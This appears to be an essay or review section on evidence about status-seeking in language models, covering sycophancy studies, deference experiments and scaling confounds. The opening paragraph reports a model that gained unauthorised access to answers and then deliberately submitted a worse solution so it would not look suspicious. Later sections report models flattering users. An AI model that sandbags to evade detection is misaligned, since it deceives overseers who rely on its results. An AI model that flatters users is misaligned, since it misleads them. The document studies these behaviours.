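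Low rates of cheating are hard to interpret too. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview in which the model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Ruth would hide her ambition for similar reasons if she became more intelligent.

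Companies and outside testers have also inferred motives from incidents where models broke rules during ordinary use, but a single incident rarely shows whether a model was trying to get a high score, finish the task or do something else.

### Flattery

Language models often tell people what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. They usually define it as agreeing with a user who is wrong, though *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that some also count excessive praise and other ways of seeking approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

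Part of the explanation is how companies train models. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, adds that the direction of the effect depends on which answers people prefer. If the people comparing answers had liked being corrected, the same method could have produced a blunt model.

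Early studies found that larger models were more likely to agree with a user's opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) applied three of Perez's tests to Google's PaLM models. In these tests, the user gave an opinion before asking a question that had no correct answer. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion raised agreement by a further 10.0%. But training the smallest model to follow instructions raised agreement by 26.0%, more than either increase in size did.

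Other results from 2026 suggest that larger models are less prone to flattery. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) examined five Qwen models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones resisted flattery more strongly. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) asked small models that can process images to score pictures of fantasy characters, and found a correlation of −0.96 between a model's size and how often it flattered. The correlation is very strong, but its p-value of 0.002 suggests a sample of only six models.

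These studies used different models and tests, so they don't show that the relationship between size and flattery has reversed over time. A larger model may be better both at working out what the user believes and at noticing that the user is wrong. Which ability has more effect on flattery could depend on whether the question has a right answer. Perez's questions about opinions gave the models no facts to check the user's view against, whereas an answer about a picture can be checked against the picture.

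Flattery is also doubtful evidence of a desire for status. Ruth may like someone who agrees with everything she says, but she probably won't respect him for it. The flatterer gives deference without receiving any. Heylighen expected people to select models that flatter, and he didn't think flattery required any drive. In Byrnes's theory of Approval Reward, a person enjoys being admired, but a model may have learned to flatter from people's approval during training and now do it out of habit, whether or not anyone approves.

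The method Højmark and colleagues used on graders could help here. Researchers could convince one copy of a model that users admire people who correct them, and another copy that users admire those who agree. If the first copy stopped flattering, the model would have been seeking approval. If both copies kept flattering, the flattery would look more like a habit.

### Rank among models

Status involves several agents, so the most direct evidence would come from models that interact. Barkett's master's thesis at Columbia University, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), adapted a 1970s experiment in which people could change their answers after seeing a partner's. Two models each rated how positive a film review was. Barkett then gave each model its partner's supposed rank and rating, let it revise its own rating, and counted how often it moved towards its partner's.

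One version used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Barkett called one a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The trainee gave way in 59% of trials and the leader in 24%. The two had identical abilities, so the difference came entirely from the titles.

Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model gave way in about 78% of trials whatever its title. The stronger one gave way in 37% when it had the senior title and about 75% when the weaker model had it. In this pair, only the stronger model's behavior depended much on rank. That could mean that it cared more about rank, or that it was better at acting the part described in its instructions.

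Barkett's thesis compares models of different ability, but it measures how often they defer, not whether they want others to defer to them. A junior doctor who accepts the consultant's diagnosis may have no interest in becoming a consultant. Barkett could have measured that desire by letting the models trade something, such as points on the task, for the senior title.

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) studied how authority develops in groups of models. Before each round, an agent received a list of its allies and adversaries and a statement about its social position. The instructions called it "a strategic social agent" and asked it to plan how to advance its desires. A model that pursues rank under these conditions may only be following instructions, rather than acting on a desire for rank.

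None of these studies measures whether the desire for status rises or falls as models become more capable. The closest evidence so far is indirect. Mazeika and colleagues found that the liking for non-coercive power showed no trend with capability, and the studies of flattery have conflicting results.

### Size, data and training

Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret. A company that builds a larger model usually also trains it on more text, newer text and with different methods. If the larger model shows less status-seeking behaviour, any of these changes could be the reason.

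In *Perturbation Probing*, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters scored 2.59 for resisting flattery, and one with 4 billion scored 13.09. But the models belonged to different generations, which the company trained differently, so size may not explain the difference. The study also found that the internal mechanism behind the behaviour depended mainly on training method, not size.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. They suspect this happens because companies train their models on much the same text. A better learner will reproduce the attitudes in that text more accurately. If people on the whole write that craving applause is undignified, a more capable model will be more likely to agree, without having worked out whether that is true. The convergence therefore may not be a sign that intelligent agents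 discover the same truths about what is worth wanting.

Their measure of capability, scores on MMLU, has a further weakness. The test consists largely of questions about academic and professional subjects, so a high score requires a lot of knowledge but is only indirect evidence of skill at planning or means-ends reasoning. Psychologists have a similar difficulty when they use vocabulary to measure intelligence.

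Researchers could reduce the confounding by training models of several sizes on the same text in the same way. Some confounding would remain, because a larger model learns more from the same text. It might learn more from novels about ambitious people, for instance, and so imitate such people better.

A cleaner comparison would keep the model the same and give it more time to think. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can limit how long they spend on it. Raising the limit makes a model better at hard problems without changing anything it has learned. When Hägele and colleagues did this with science questions, accuracy improved, and mistakes became slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

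None of these studies used the technique to measure a desire for status, though it would be fairly easy to do. Researchers could offer a model a choice between credit for a discovery and a better chance of making the next one, first with a few seconds to think and then with an hour. They would also have to read the model's reasoning, since the extra time could help it work out which answer they hope for.
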